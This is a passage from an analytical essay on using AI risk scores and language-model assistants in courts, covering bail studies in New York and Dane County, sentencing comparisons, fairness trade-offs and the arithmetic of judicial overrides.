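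*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also sets a condition for holding someone responsible, which it calls tracing. The system's behavior must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A judge meets this condition for her own ruling but usually not for the tool, because she can't change its weights, document collection or instructions. When a shared tool has a fault, each judge is responsible for her own orders, but only the maintainers can remove the fault.

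According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the law professor Adam Samaha partly defends rubber-stamping, arguing that it can help overworked officials reach decent decisions with a tolerable amount of work. That is plausible for an uncontested extension of time, which a judge can easily reverse. But this defense works only if the recommendation is good enough to stamp, so it can't justify using a faulty tool.

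A better reply is that courts can improve the conditions of review. Green accepts that people may do better if they decide before seeing a tool's advice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes recent work that gives people a more active part in the decision, partly to counter over-reliance and loss of skill. A court could also estimate c by inserting known errors into drafts of decided cases and counting how many its judges find.

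Green's remedy is compatible with this. He wants institutions to oversee algorithms, so that an agency would have to justify using the tool, show evidence that the planned human review works, and get public approval before adopting it. New York's arrangements don't go that far. *From Process to Evidence* reports that approval of a product there means it is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task, and that the structure is suited to issuing guidance rather than producing evidence. Tests on decided cases would provide much of the evidence about review before any litigant was at risk, though supporters of a gradual start can fairly object that some of it comes only from using the tool in live cases.

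### Learning at the litigants' expense

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Wu that judges "just can't gamble" with a technology that nobody fully understands and that is known to hallucinate. Hochman makes a similar point about criminal cases, where a mistake could send someone to prison or wrongly set someone free. Neither mentions consent, but their argument leads naturally to it. If a court improves a tool by finding its failures in live cases, those failures harm the people in those cases, most of whom won't be back in court to benefit from the improvement.

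Tasioulas opens his chapter with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. One kind treats slaves by trial and error and explains nothing, while the other explains the illness to free patients and doesn't prescribe until they consent.

Litigants in California may not know that a court is testing a tool on their cases. CalMatters asked the Los Angeles and Riverside courts whether plaintiffs knew, and both refused to say. Their policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. A Los Angeles spokesperson said the testing uses motions that judges have already decided, but the contract allows tests on live cases. Court officials also told the Los Angeles Times that judges in the pilot must review and edit the tool's drafts before adopting them as tentative rulings, which seems inconsistent with testing only on decided motions. By contrast, the 12 British judges signed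 consent forms before their hour-long discussions about AI.

Medical research has stricter rules. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to tell competent volunteers about a study's aims and risks, get their consent, and let them withdraw at any time. American rules permit certain emergency studies on patients who can't consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. Researchers must first consult the community, announce the study publicly, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. These emergency rules are probably the closer model for courts, because individual consent is difficult to get when one party wants the faster procedure and the other doesn't.

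Medical trials often also have stopping rules, which researchers write before they see any results. One common rule ends a trial early if a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. A court could set a similar rule. Suppose it knows that 5% of its unaided draft orders contain a serious error. It could decide in advance to stop using the tool if 14 or more of the tool's first 100 drafts contain one, since a tool with a true error rate of 5% would do that badly only about once in 2,000 trials. The court would first have to count the errors in its unaided drafts. Los Angeles officials would not describe in detail their criteria for deciding whether their tool can safely expand to criminal and family cases.

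The best reply is that courts without AI also make errors, and nobody consents to those. An asylum applicant doesn't agree to be assigned a judge who denies 95% of claims. Suppose judges alone decide 50 of 1,000 eviction cases wrongly, and judges with a new tool decide 40 wrongly. The tool might have prevented 25 errors and caused 15 new ones. The 15 people who lost because of it have a real grievance, but withdrawing the tool would bring back the 25 errors it prevented.

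This reply is convincing once a court has those numbers, but much less so at the start of a pilot, when nobody knows whether the tool will cause 15 new errors or 60. Human error can justify keeping a tool that reduces the total number of errors, but it can't justify an experiment with no limit on the harm. In England and Wales, where judges now have access to Microsoft Copilot, the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) finds that deployment is well ahead of independent evidence about its effects on the people the justice system serves.

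To get such evidence, one of the British judges suggested giving AI assistance to a random half of judges and checking whether fewer of their decisions are appealed. Other participants saw practical barriers, and one said it would take 500 years to generate enough data. That may be true of a supreme court, but a court that handles thousands of similar claims a year could produce enough data much faster. Courts can also reopen a case if they later find that a fault affected it, a remedy that medicine often lacks. A promise to do so would make early testing considerably fairer, though it wouldn't give an evicted family back the months they lost.

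### What better performance would answer

A tool that never invented a citation would remove one of Posner's two concerns. Fewer failures would also reduce the harm to litigants, but wouldn't give them notice or a say. A court can provide notice whatever the tool's error rate.

Improving the tool can reduce the number of wrong final results but leave a judge whose review makes them worse. Suppose the makers cut the tool's error rate from 10% to 2%, and the judge becomes less careful and catches only a fifth of its errors. If she still spoils 3% of the good outputs, about 4.5% of the final results will be wrong. That is better than the earlier 7.7%, but worse than the 2% that would be wrong if she changed nothing. A critic could conclude that her review has become a formality, and a supporter of AI judges could conclude that she should stop reviewing, but both would need to know the real rates.

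Hochman's objection could grow stronger as the tool improves. A judge has good reason to trust drafts that are almost always right, so she may adopt them with less and less thought. The results would usually be correct, but she would no longer really be deciding. Only a rule about the order of work, or a judge's own discipline, can prevent that.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument does not depend on how accurate the AI is, since the monster he imagines predicts perfectly. If a human must decide whether to take a child from her parents, no field trial can show otherwise. Legislatures and constitutional courts have to settle which rulings require a human.

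### Five questions of fact

The rest of the dispute turns on five questions that evidence could help answer.

1. **What can past cases teach a tool?** Supporters expect old records to contain useful patterns. Critics expect the tool to learn earlier judges' mistakes along with their good decisions, and they point out that nobody can see how a detained person would have behaved if released.
2. **Do judges decide better with a tool than without one?** The tool's accuracy alone can't settle this.
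3. **Do judges catch the tool's errors?** The modest version of the gradual plan depends heavily on this. Green thinks they mostly don't.
4. **What do early failures do to the tool's use?** They might lead to repairs and more careful use. They might also make judges abandon a tool that errs less than they do, or give its owners a reason to hide the failures.
5. **Do repairs accumulate?** Supporters expect each correction cycle to leave fewer faults than the last. Critics expect some repairs to introduce new faults, and changes in the law or in the population to make old repairs obsolete.

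## Whether past cases give a tool the right answers to learn

To learn from past cases, a tool needs examples labeled with the right answer. People who build a spam filter can get such examples by marking messages as junk. Court files are less helpful because they show whether released defendants came back for trial, but not whether detained defendants would have. They also record the length of a burglar's sentence, but that doesn't establish how many years he deserved.

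### Outcomes nobody could observe

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but the judge also notices whether a relative has come to vouch for each one, which the court's database has no field for. She releases the 60 who have a relative with them and detains the other 40.

| Group | People | Would miss court if released | Decision | Missed hearings on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative in court | 60 | 6 | Release | 6 |
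| No relative in court | 40 | 20 | Detain | – |
| All | 100 | 26 | – | 6 |

Suppose a court releases 60 of 100 defendants and detains the other 40. Six of the 60 miss court, and 20 of the 40 would have missed it if released. A developer who trains a risk score only on the released defendants would give all 100 people a 10% risk. If the court then trusts the score and releases everyone, 26 people will miss court instead of the predicted 10. A careless developer who counts the 40 detained people as having missed nothing would put the risk at 6%.

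This is the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that the judge's own choices determine which outcomes anyone can observe, so the released defendants are not a random sample. Collecting a million more cases from the same judge would only make the developer more certain of the 10% figure. Revalidation wouldn't help either if the new test cases also came from people this judge had released, because 10% of them really do miss court.

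The fault would therefore stay hidden as long as the judge overrode the score whenever no relative appeared, and would cause failures only when she began to rely on the score. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to relax supervision because a tool has done well under it.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Defendants in New York City go before whichever judge is sitting that day, and some judges release far more people than others. This comes close to an experiment in which courts release people at random to see what they do. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal article 2018) used these differences to compare judges with an algorithm, drawing on data from 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013.

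New York law required judges at these hearings to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The model therefore predicts missed appearances, labeled "crime" in the paper for convenience. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before. The algorithm builds small trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. The inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age.

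The model's AUC was 0.707 on released defendants whose cases it had not been trained on, which is within the range of the simple points-based tools. Its value was clearer among the riskiest defendants. The model gave the top 1% an average 62.6% risk of missing court, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, which is somewhat below the prediction but much too high for the judges to have picked out the safe ones.

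The judges might still have known about the risk and accepted it because they thought jail before trial was worse. To test this, Kleinberg and his coauthors sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing only judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges ranked defendants by risk, the stricter group would have jailed the riskiest people the lenient group let go. The additional defendants it jailed could all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

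Those extra detentions reduced missed appearances by 9.9%. Detaining the same number of people in the model's order would have reduced them by 20.1%. This is the most convincing part of the study because it largely avoids the selective labels problem. The model only picks people to detain from those whom lenient judges had released, so the files record what those people did. The comparison would be unfair if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks that aren't recorded in the database. The researchers checked this by training a model only on defendants whom lenient judges had released, and it predicted outcomes well for the other judges' defendants too.

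The famous figures come from a calculation in which the model decides every case. If it released as many people as the judges did, there would be 24.7% fewer missed appearances. If it instead kept missed appearances at the same level, the share of defendants in jail would fall from 26.4% to 15.4%, a cut of about 42%. The researchers could not observe how detained people would have behaved if released, so they assumed it would be like released people with similar records. That assumption is badly wrong in the example with the relatives.

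Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also tested the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. Even then, the tool would reduce missed appearances by roughly 14%, or the number of people in jail by roughly 19%. These reductions are about 58% and 44% of the original gains, but would still be large improvements.

No judge used the model, however. The calculation assumes that judges would always follow it, and the authors write that only pilots could show the actual effect. The model was also compared with judges who already had advice from a six-item checklist. In felony cases from 40 large urban counties, where the model predicted new arrests as well as missed appearances, the simulated gains were smaller, either 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people detained.

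The boosted trees gave a gain 25% larger than logistic regression would have, so a simpler formula of the kind behind the PSA would have achieved about four fifths of the improvement.

All of this assumes that judges and the model have the same goal. A judge might reasonably release a man who is the only person caring for his children, even if he is likely to miss court. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a more cautious test. Roughly, it allows for a range of values the judge might hold and, within certain limits, for things she might know that the files omit, then checks whether accurate predictions could explain her decisions. If they couldn't, she is making systematic mistakes. Courthouse News quotes Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make such mistakes. The figure is a minimum, because a judge with poor predictions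 passes if some permitted set of values happens to fit her decisions. It doesn't measure how much a tool would help the judges who fail.

Kleinberg's team also used the New York data to train a second model to predict whether a judge would release someone, then ranked defendants for release by that prediction. This model did much better than the judges whose decisions it was trained to predict. A model fitted to thousands of decisions averages out much of the noise in each one. A tool trained on past rulings can therefore outperform the judges who made them, at least where the judges' errors differ from case to case.

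### Sentences and the average judge

The researchers chose bail because judges are supposed to base it on a prediction. They warn that it would be foolish to claim to improve sentencing just by predicting reoffending, since a sentence has other aims.

Suppose a court sends a first-time burglar to prison for three years and he never offends again. Perhaps the sentence worked, or perhaps a fine would have worked just as well. If the judge's aim was to give him the punishment he deserved, his later conduct doesn't show whether she got it right. Developers therefore have no later event that shows which sentence was right, so they train the tool on what other judges did.

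*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compares the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model came closer to the judges' mean sentence than the judges themselves did. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. It treats the mean as a minimal standard and suggests that a model closer to the mean than the judges are is also closer to any plausible correct answer.

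A program can be closer than the typical judge to the average sentence and still be further from the right one. Suppose five judges give the same burglar 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their mean is 6 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that recommends 7 years differs from it by one year. But if the right sentence were 3 years, the program would be wrong by 4 years and the judges by 3.4 years on average.

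Whatever the right sentence is, the mean of the judges' sentences can't be further from it than the judges are on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example, the mean is wrong by 3 years and the judges by an average of 3.4. A defendant who fears a very harsh judge might therefore prefer the mean to a judge assigned at random. But errors that all the judges share do not cancel, and a program that matches the mean repeats them.

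A second study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), used real cases and found a strong correlation between the models' sentences and those the courts had imposed. The models were about as severe as the courts and gave similar answers when the researchers ran them again. This is good evidence that such a model could flag an unusual sentence for a second look, but it can't show whether that sentence is better or worse than the usual one.

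### Which judge a tool should learn from

Averaging judges' decisions makes most sense if the judges are all trying to apply the same rule and sometimes make mistakes. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, they seem to be applying different rules. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates there. The magistrates decided whether people accused of the more serious misdemeanors could be released on a personal bond, which requires no cash up front.

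For each magistrate, the researchers generated all the small decision trees that predicted their decisions about as well as the best one. They then set aside the cases that every tree got wrong, which were 2% to 33% of the total, depending on the magistrate. On the remaining cases, a small tree using facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations matched 75% to 100% of a magistrate's decisions.

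The paper concludes that the magistrates generally behave like algorithms. The figures are less impressive than they look, partly because the researchers had already removed the hardest cases. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a formula that always refused would score highly too.

The researchers read the hearing records and forms for a sample of the cases that no tree could predict. In every one, they found an error in the data, charges from outside the county that were missing from the database, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but nobody had coded. A developer might have mistaken these decisions for arbitrary ones and trained the tool to ignore them. In some of them, the magistrate was right to depart from the pattern because it was based on a false or incomplete record.

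The magistrates were fairly consistent individually, deciding similar cases the same way 76% of the time. Two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time, which Manchanda and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

A tool trained on the decisions of all 21 magistrates would learn a blend of their rules, with more weight on those who hear the most cases. For a 22-year-old, it might compromise between two views of youth and apply a rule that no magistrate follows. Someone has to decide whether youth should count for or against release, and more cases from the same magistrates won't settle that. Showing the magistrates where they disagree might be a better first use of the data than building a tool from it.

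### Language models and the letter of the law

Language-model assistants learn from a much wider range of text than one court's files, which raises the question of whose way of judging they pick up. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 federal judges. The participant decides a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The appeal has four versions, which independently vary whether the file portrays the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agrees with precedent.

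Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but the sympathetic portrayal did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, but none worked. They called the model a "formalist judge."

Their sequel used an experiment from Spamann and Klerman's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023) on how judges decide which state's law applies to a dispute. Some courts use a fixed rule and others use an open-ended standard, which critics fear leaves room for bias. The judges followed the law more often under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they still made errors under it. GPT made no errors and was equally consistent under the rule and the standard.

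A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that these results show the judges' fallibility, their superior wisdom, or perhaps both. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I’ll Be the Judge of That!*, point to Posner and Saran's suggestion that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. In a summary of their work, Posner and Saran argue that AI should support human judgment and not try to replicate it.

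The experiments show that the model followed the law as the experimenters understood it, but they can't settle whether a judge should depart from the law for a sympathetic party, which people disagree about. The size of the sympathy effect is also uncertain, because only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case. A sympathetic life story probably shouldn't matter in an appeal about a point of law, but much of the same information would be legally relevant in a sentencing hearing, and an assistant that overlooked it there would be making a mistake.

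*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examined the tension between law and fairness on a larger scale, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. It compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the two considerations, but the models mostly didn't. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking them to predict what a judge would decide made them less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

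One possible explanation is that judges write opinions to justify their rulings. A judge who feels sorry for a defendant will usually give a legal reason for helping him and leave out the sympathy. A model trained on millions of pages of these opinions would learn a lot about the law but little about what actually influenced the judges. None of these studies tests that explanation, and the way companies later train their models may also matter.

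Katz and Zamir's work implies that one sentence in a court assistant's instructions can determine how much fairness counts in every draft. This makes the assistant easy to adjust, but whoever writes that sentence makes a choice that judges have so far made case by case.

### Bias in arrest records

Risk scores avoid some of these problems because they learn from what defendants did later. But the usual record of a new crime is an arrest, and an arrest also depends on the police.

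Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two neighborhoods, and 300 in each commit a new offense. The police patrol the first neighborhood more heavily, so they arrest 150 of the 300 there and only 75 in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are therefore 15% and 7.5%. A tool trained on these records will rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Testing won't reveal the error, because the tests also count arrests.

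The same policing affects the inputs. Someone from the heavily patrolled neighborhood is more likely to have a pending charge, which raises the PSA's scores. A missed court date is a better outcome to predict in this respect, because the court records it no matter how heavily police patrol the neighborhood.

A formula can reproduce racial bias even if it leaves out race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that harmless-looking facts such as ZIP code and age are correlated with race; in American data, for example, Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out gender can also overstate women's risk, since they may reoffend less than men with the same record. Developers can try to strip correlations with race from the data or add a fairness constraint when they fit the formula, but neither method can recover offenses that the police never recorded.

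Judges' past decisions add another distortion. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that racial discrimination explained about two thirds of the gap between the rates at which New York City judges released white and Black defendants. To separate discrimination from real differences in risk, they had to estimate how all defendants of each race would have behaved if released. They did this by comparing judges with different release rates and extending the pattern to a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone.

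A tool trained to copy those judges would copy their discrimination. A tool trained on the behavior of released defendants might err in the opposite direction. If judges released Black defendants only when they seemed unusually safe, those in the training data would be safer than detained Black defendants with the same record, and the score would understate the risk for Black defendants as a whole. The rule "bias in, bias out" is therefore too simple, and a developer who corrects for bias without working out its direction could make the tool worse.

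Courts can't count on newer or larger language models to solve this. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), an audit of how fairly such models decide cases, found that neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect on its fairness.

### Why no repair satisfies every measure of fairness

Even with perfect records, a tool can't treat two groups equally by every reasonable measure if one group reoffends more often. The proof takes only a few lines. For any group, let

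- p be the base rate, the share of people who reoffend;
- PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend;
- FNR (false negative rate) be the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk;
- FPR (false positive rate) be the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool labels high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

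FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR has to differ as well. The only exception is a tool with no false positives at all. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, the numbers for two groups of 1,000 people look like this:

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labeled high risk, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
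| Labeled high risk, but don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, people labelled "high risk" have a 60% chance of reoffending. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get that label as those in the other group.

The best-known dispute over a risk tool began in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the same score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, so the two sides were arguing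 about which error rate matters.

A repair can only shift the inequality from one measure to another. Suppose the maintainers raise the cut-off for group A until its false positive rate matches group B's 17%. The tool might then correctly label 200 of group A's 500 reoffenders high risk, along with 86 people who don't reoffend. It would miss 60% of reoffenders in group A and 40% in group B, and a "high risk" label would mean a 70% chance of reoffending in group A and 60% in group B. The judge would also have to accept different cut-offs for different groups, which may be illegal if the groups are defined by race.

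Someone therefore has to choose a measure before the repairs begin. Otherwise the maintainers could reduce false positives this year, get complaints about missed reoffenders next year, and count the fixes for both as improvements. A judge has good reason to want a label that means the same for everyone. A defendant who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble cares more about the false positive rate. Biased arrest records make the choice harder, because part of the difference between the groups' arrest rates may come from policing. In that case, a label that predicts arrest equally well for both groups doesn't predict crime equally well.

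### Old law and old caseloads

A tool that learned the right answers can still be wrong later. Suppose a court starts sending text-message reminders and missed hearings fall by a quarter. Defendants to whom the tool assigns a 40% risk of missing a hearing would then have a true risk of 30%. If the reminders help everyone equally, only a check of calibration would reveal the problem.

Changes in who reaches the judge can have a similar effect. The New York study left out 272,381 arrests in which the police gave the person a ticket to appear in court. If the police issued these tickets more often, the easiest cases would no longer reach bail hearings, and the remaining defendants might be riskier than earlier defendants with the same recorded facts.

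Reforms can make older decisions useless as training examples. Harris County used to set bail from a fixed schedule of cash amounts, which kept many poor defendants in jail. A consent decree in 2019 ended that system for misdemeanors and gave magistrates more discretion in more serious misdemeanor cases. The county's public data go back to 2009, but Manchanda and her coauthors used only cases from 2020 onward, when the new rules were in steady use. A tool trained on all the data would have learned partly from decisions made under the old system.

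Outcomes can also change quickly without a new statute. Most of the American immigration judges TRAC followed from 2021 to 2026 became harsher. An asylum predictor trained on the early years would have greatly overestimated applicants' chances in 2026. Retraining it on the later years would make it accurate again, but wouldn't show which period's decisions were better.

The usual way of testing a tool can miss all this. Developers often split their cases at random into a training set and a test set, so both contain the same mixture of years. They should instead train the tool on earlier cases and test it on later ones to find out how it will do next year. Kleinberg's team ran a check of this kind and also set aside the last six months of their data for a final test, but the data covered only five years, a short period for a court.

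When the law changes, an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation is easier to update than a tool trained to predict rulings. Suppose a legislature shortens the deadline for contract suits from three years to two. The assistant's maintainer can replace the statute in its document collection the same day and mark the old rulings as superseded. But a predictor trained on 400 rulings under the old deadline and 10 under the new one will mostly follow the 400. If its maintainer removes those, only ten cases are left to train it on.

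## Whether judges decide better with a risk score

Kleinberg and colleagues only simulated what would happen if judges followed their model. The best evidence on what real judges do with a risk score comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers let a judge see the PSA's scores in a random half of cases. The scores changed some of his decisions but did not measurably reduce his errors.

### The Dane County trial

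In Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, anyone still in jail after an arrest goes before a commissioner, a judicial officer who handles first hearings. The commissioner usually spends three to seven minutes on each person and mainly chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person leave without paying, and cash bail, which the person has to deposit before leaving.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Court staff gave the commissioner a printout only for even-numbered cases. It showed the three PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation from the county's matrix. In every case, he had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers could tell him about the defendant's record, job and family. Staff calculated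 the scores for all cases, so the researchers knew what the tool would have recommended in those where he got no printout.

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The most detailed analyses cover 1,891 cases from its first year, counting only each person's first arrest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the recommendations with the decisions.

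| Tool recommended | Judge ordered | Scores withheld | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | | 943 | 948 |

The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases when he couldn't see its recommendation and in 75.5% when he could. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% for the cases with scores shown, but these counts support 75.5%.) Most of the agreement therefore didn't depend on his seeing the recommendation. The share of people who had to post cash barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%.

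To test whether the judge's decisions improved, Ben-Michael and his coauthors look at two kinds of error. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a new offense. The other is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. They can't observe needless cash bail directly because of the selective labels problem, but randomization lets them compare how common it was in the two groups.

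Both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Let TN be the share of all cases in which the judge correctly gave such a person a signature bond, and FP the share in which he needlessly required cash. TN + FP is then the same in both groups, apart from chance, so

FP(shown) − FP(withheld) = TN(withheld) − TN(shown)

If correct signature bonds are one percentage point more common in one group, needless cash bail must be one point rarer there.

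In the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new arrests, for example, the share of people who got a signature bond and had no new arrest was 52.4% with the scores withheld and 53.1% with them shown, so needless cash bail was 0.7 points rarer with the scores. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these two kinds of error were just under two points less common with the scores. The same calculation for missed court dates gives just under one point more errors with the scores.

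Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used a slightly updated dataset and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. But a null result from one year doesn't rule out a modest effect, since the margin of error in the raw comparison for new arrests is about seven points either way.

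The full trial had similar results. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the scores moved judges' decisions modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the scores were available and 58% when they weren't. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of all cases with scores and 27% of those without. The researchers also found no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

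The researchers offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA may have done a poor job of distinguishing high-risk people from low-risk ones in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail decisions may have little effect on how people behave. They estimate that only about 5% of people would cause trouble after one bail decision but not after a stricter one. If so, even a judge with perfect foresight could have prevented very little trouble by setting bail more accurately.

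That estimate also shows a weakness in how Ben-Michael and his coauthors count errors. If the judge requires cash from a man who pays it and commits a burglary the next week, they count the decision as correct, although it didn't prevent the burglary. They acknowledge that a better definition would consider what happens both with and without a cash requirement, but say it would require stronger assumptions.

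*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) found in its first-year data that the type and amount of bail varied less when the commissioner had the risk-score printout. Some courts would welcome this consistency, which has some value even if it doesn't reduce crime.

### One judge's opinion of the tool

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one commissioner, Jason Hanson, who held "the overwhelming majority" of the hearings, according to Greiner and colleagues. The Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing before another commissioner, Brian Asmus, who was deciding whether to release a man with three pending misdemeanor cases. Asmus said it was "a close call" and followed the PSA, ordering a signature bond. Still, the trial is much better evidence about Hanson than about judges in general, and a judge with less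 experience or worse instincts might have gained more from the scores.

Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions, so a court that evaluated the pilot by asking him would have considered it a success. When a researcher asked him in December 2019 what he would say if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new offenses or time in jail, he replied, "I'd be astonished."

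Dane County was unusually willing to test its tool, but it didn't wait for the results either before deciding to expand the tool's use. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), a memo by the county official Colleen Clark-Bernhardt, announced that staff would print scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The first report on the trial came out in August 2020.

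### How the tool would have done alone

The tool never decided cases by itself, but the trial still allows a partial comparison between its recommendations and Hanson's decisions. When the two agreed, they were right or wrong together, so only their disagreements matter. In the group without scores, Hanson gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and court records show what those people did. He also required cash bail from 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those 89 would have behaved on signature bonds, so Ben-Michael and his coauthors calculated the best and worst cases for the tool.

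Even so, they could conclude that the tool would have required cash needlessly more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate for new violent arrests was also significantly higher. This is partly because of how they measured errors. The tool recommended cash for 36% of people, but only about 5% had a new violent arrest, so most of those recommendations had to count as errors.

For missed court dates, the result depends on how one weighs the errors. The data clearly favor the judge only if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then misses court. They don't clearly favor the tool at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. An older language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts about each defendant.

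The New York study, which this seems to contradict, tested a different kind of tool. Kleinberg's team trained a model on local cases, while the PSA uses one formula everywhere, and Dane County used a matrix to turn PSA scores into recommendations. The fault may lie in that matrix. Hanson paid the matrix little attention because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. A county could quickly make its matrix more lenient without changing the formula.

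Ben-Michael and his coauthors also looked for the best rule for when to show the judge a recommendation. For new arrests, the best rule was to show one only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag. This would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing a recommendation.

### How often an override has to be right

The judge departed from the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where he was shown a score. Whether these overrides help depends on how well he chooses them.

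Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 200 of them wrong, and a judge overrides 300. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a right one creates an error. If she chooses which ones to override at random, about 60 of them will be wrong and 240 will be right. The number of errors then rises from 200 to about 200 − 60 + 240 = 380.

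Now suppose she is much more perceptive, and 150 of her 300 overrides correct wrong recommendations. She has caught three quarters of the tool's 200 errors, but her other 150 overrides replace correct recommendations with wrong decisions. The total is still 200 errors, though 150 of them now affect different people.

In general, if W recommendations are wrong and the judge overrides n of them, h of which were wrong, the number of errors left is

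W − h + (n − h) = W + n − 2h

Overriding a tool's recommendations reduces errors only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. When a tool is right 80% of the time, a judge needs strong evidence in a particular case before she can expect an override to be more likely to correct an error than to cause one.

The threshold shifts if one kind of error is worse than the other. If needless cash bail is twice as bad as a missed court date, replacing cash with a signature bond is worthwhile when more than a third of the overridden recommendations were wrong. In Dane County, 162 of the 232 overrides were lenient in this way, so Hanson's record looks better to someone who considers needless cash bail the worse error.

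Laboratory experiments suggest that people override an algorithm's advice too often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending better than people who didn't, but still significantly worse than the algorithm alone. In another experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. Participants in such experiments are mostly laypeople reading short descriptions, so they lack a judge's experience and the extra information that might justify an override.

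### What better judges notice

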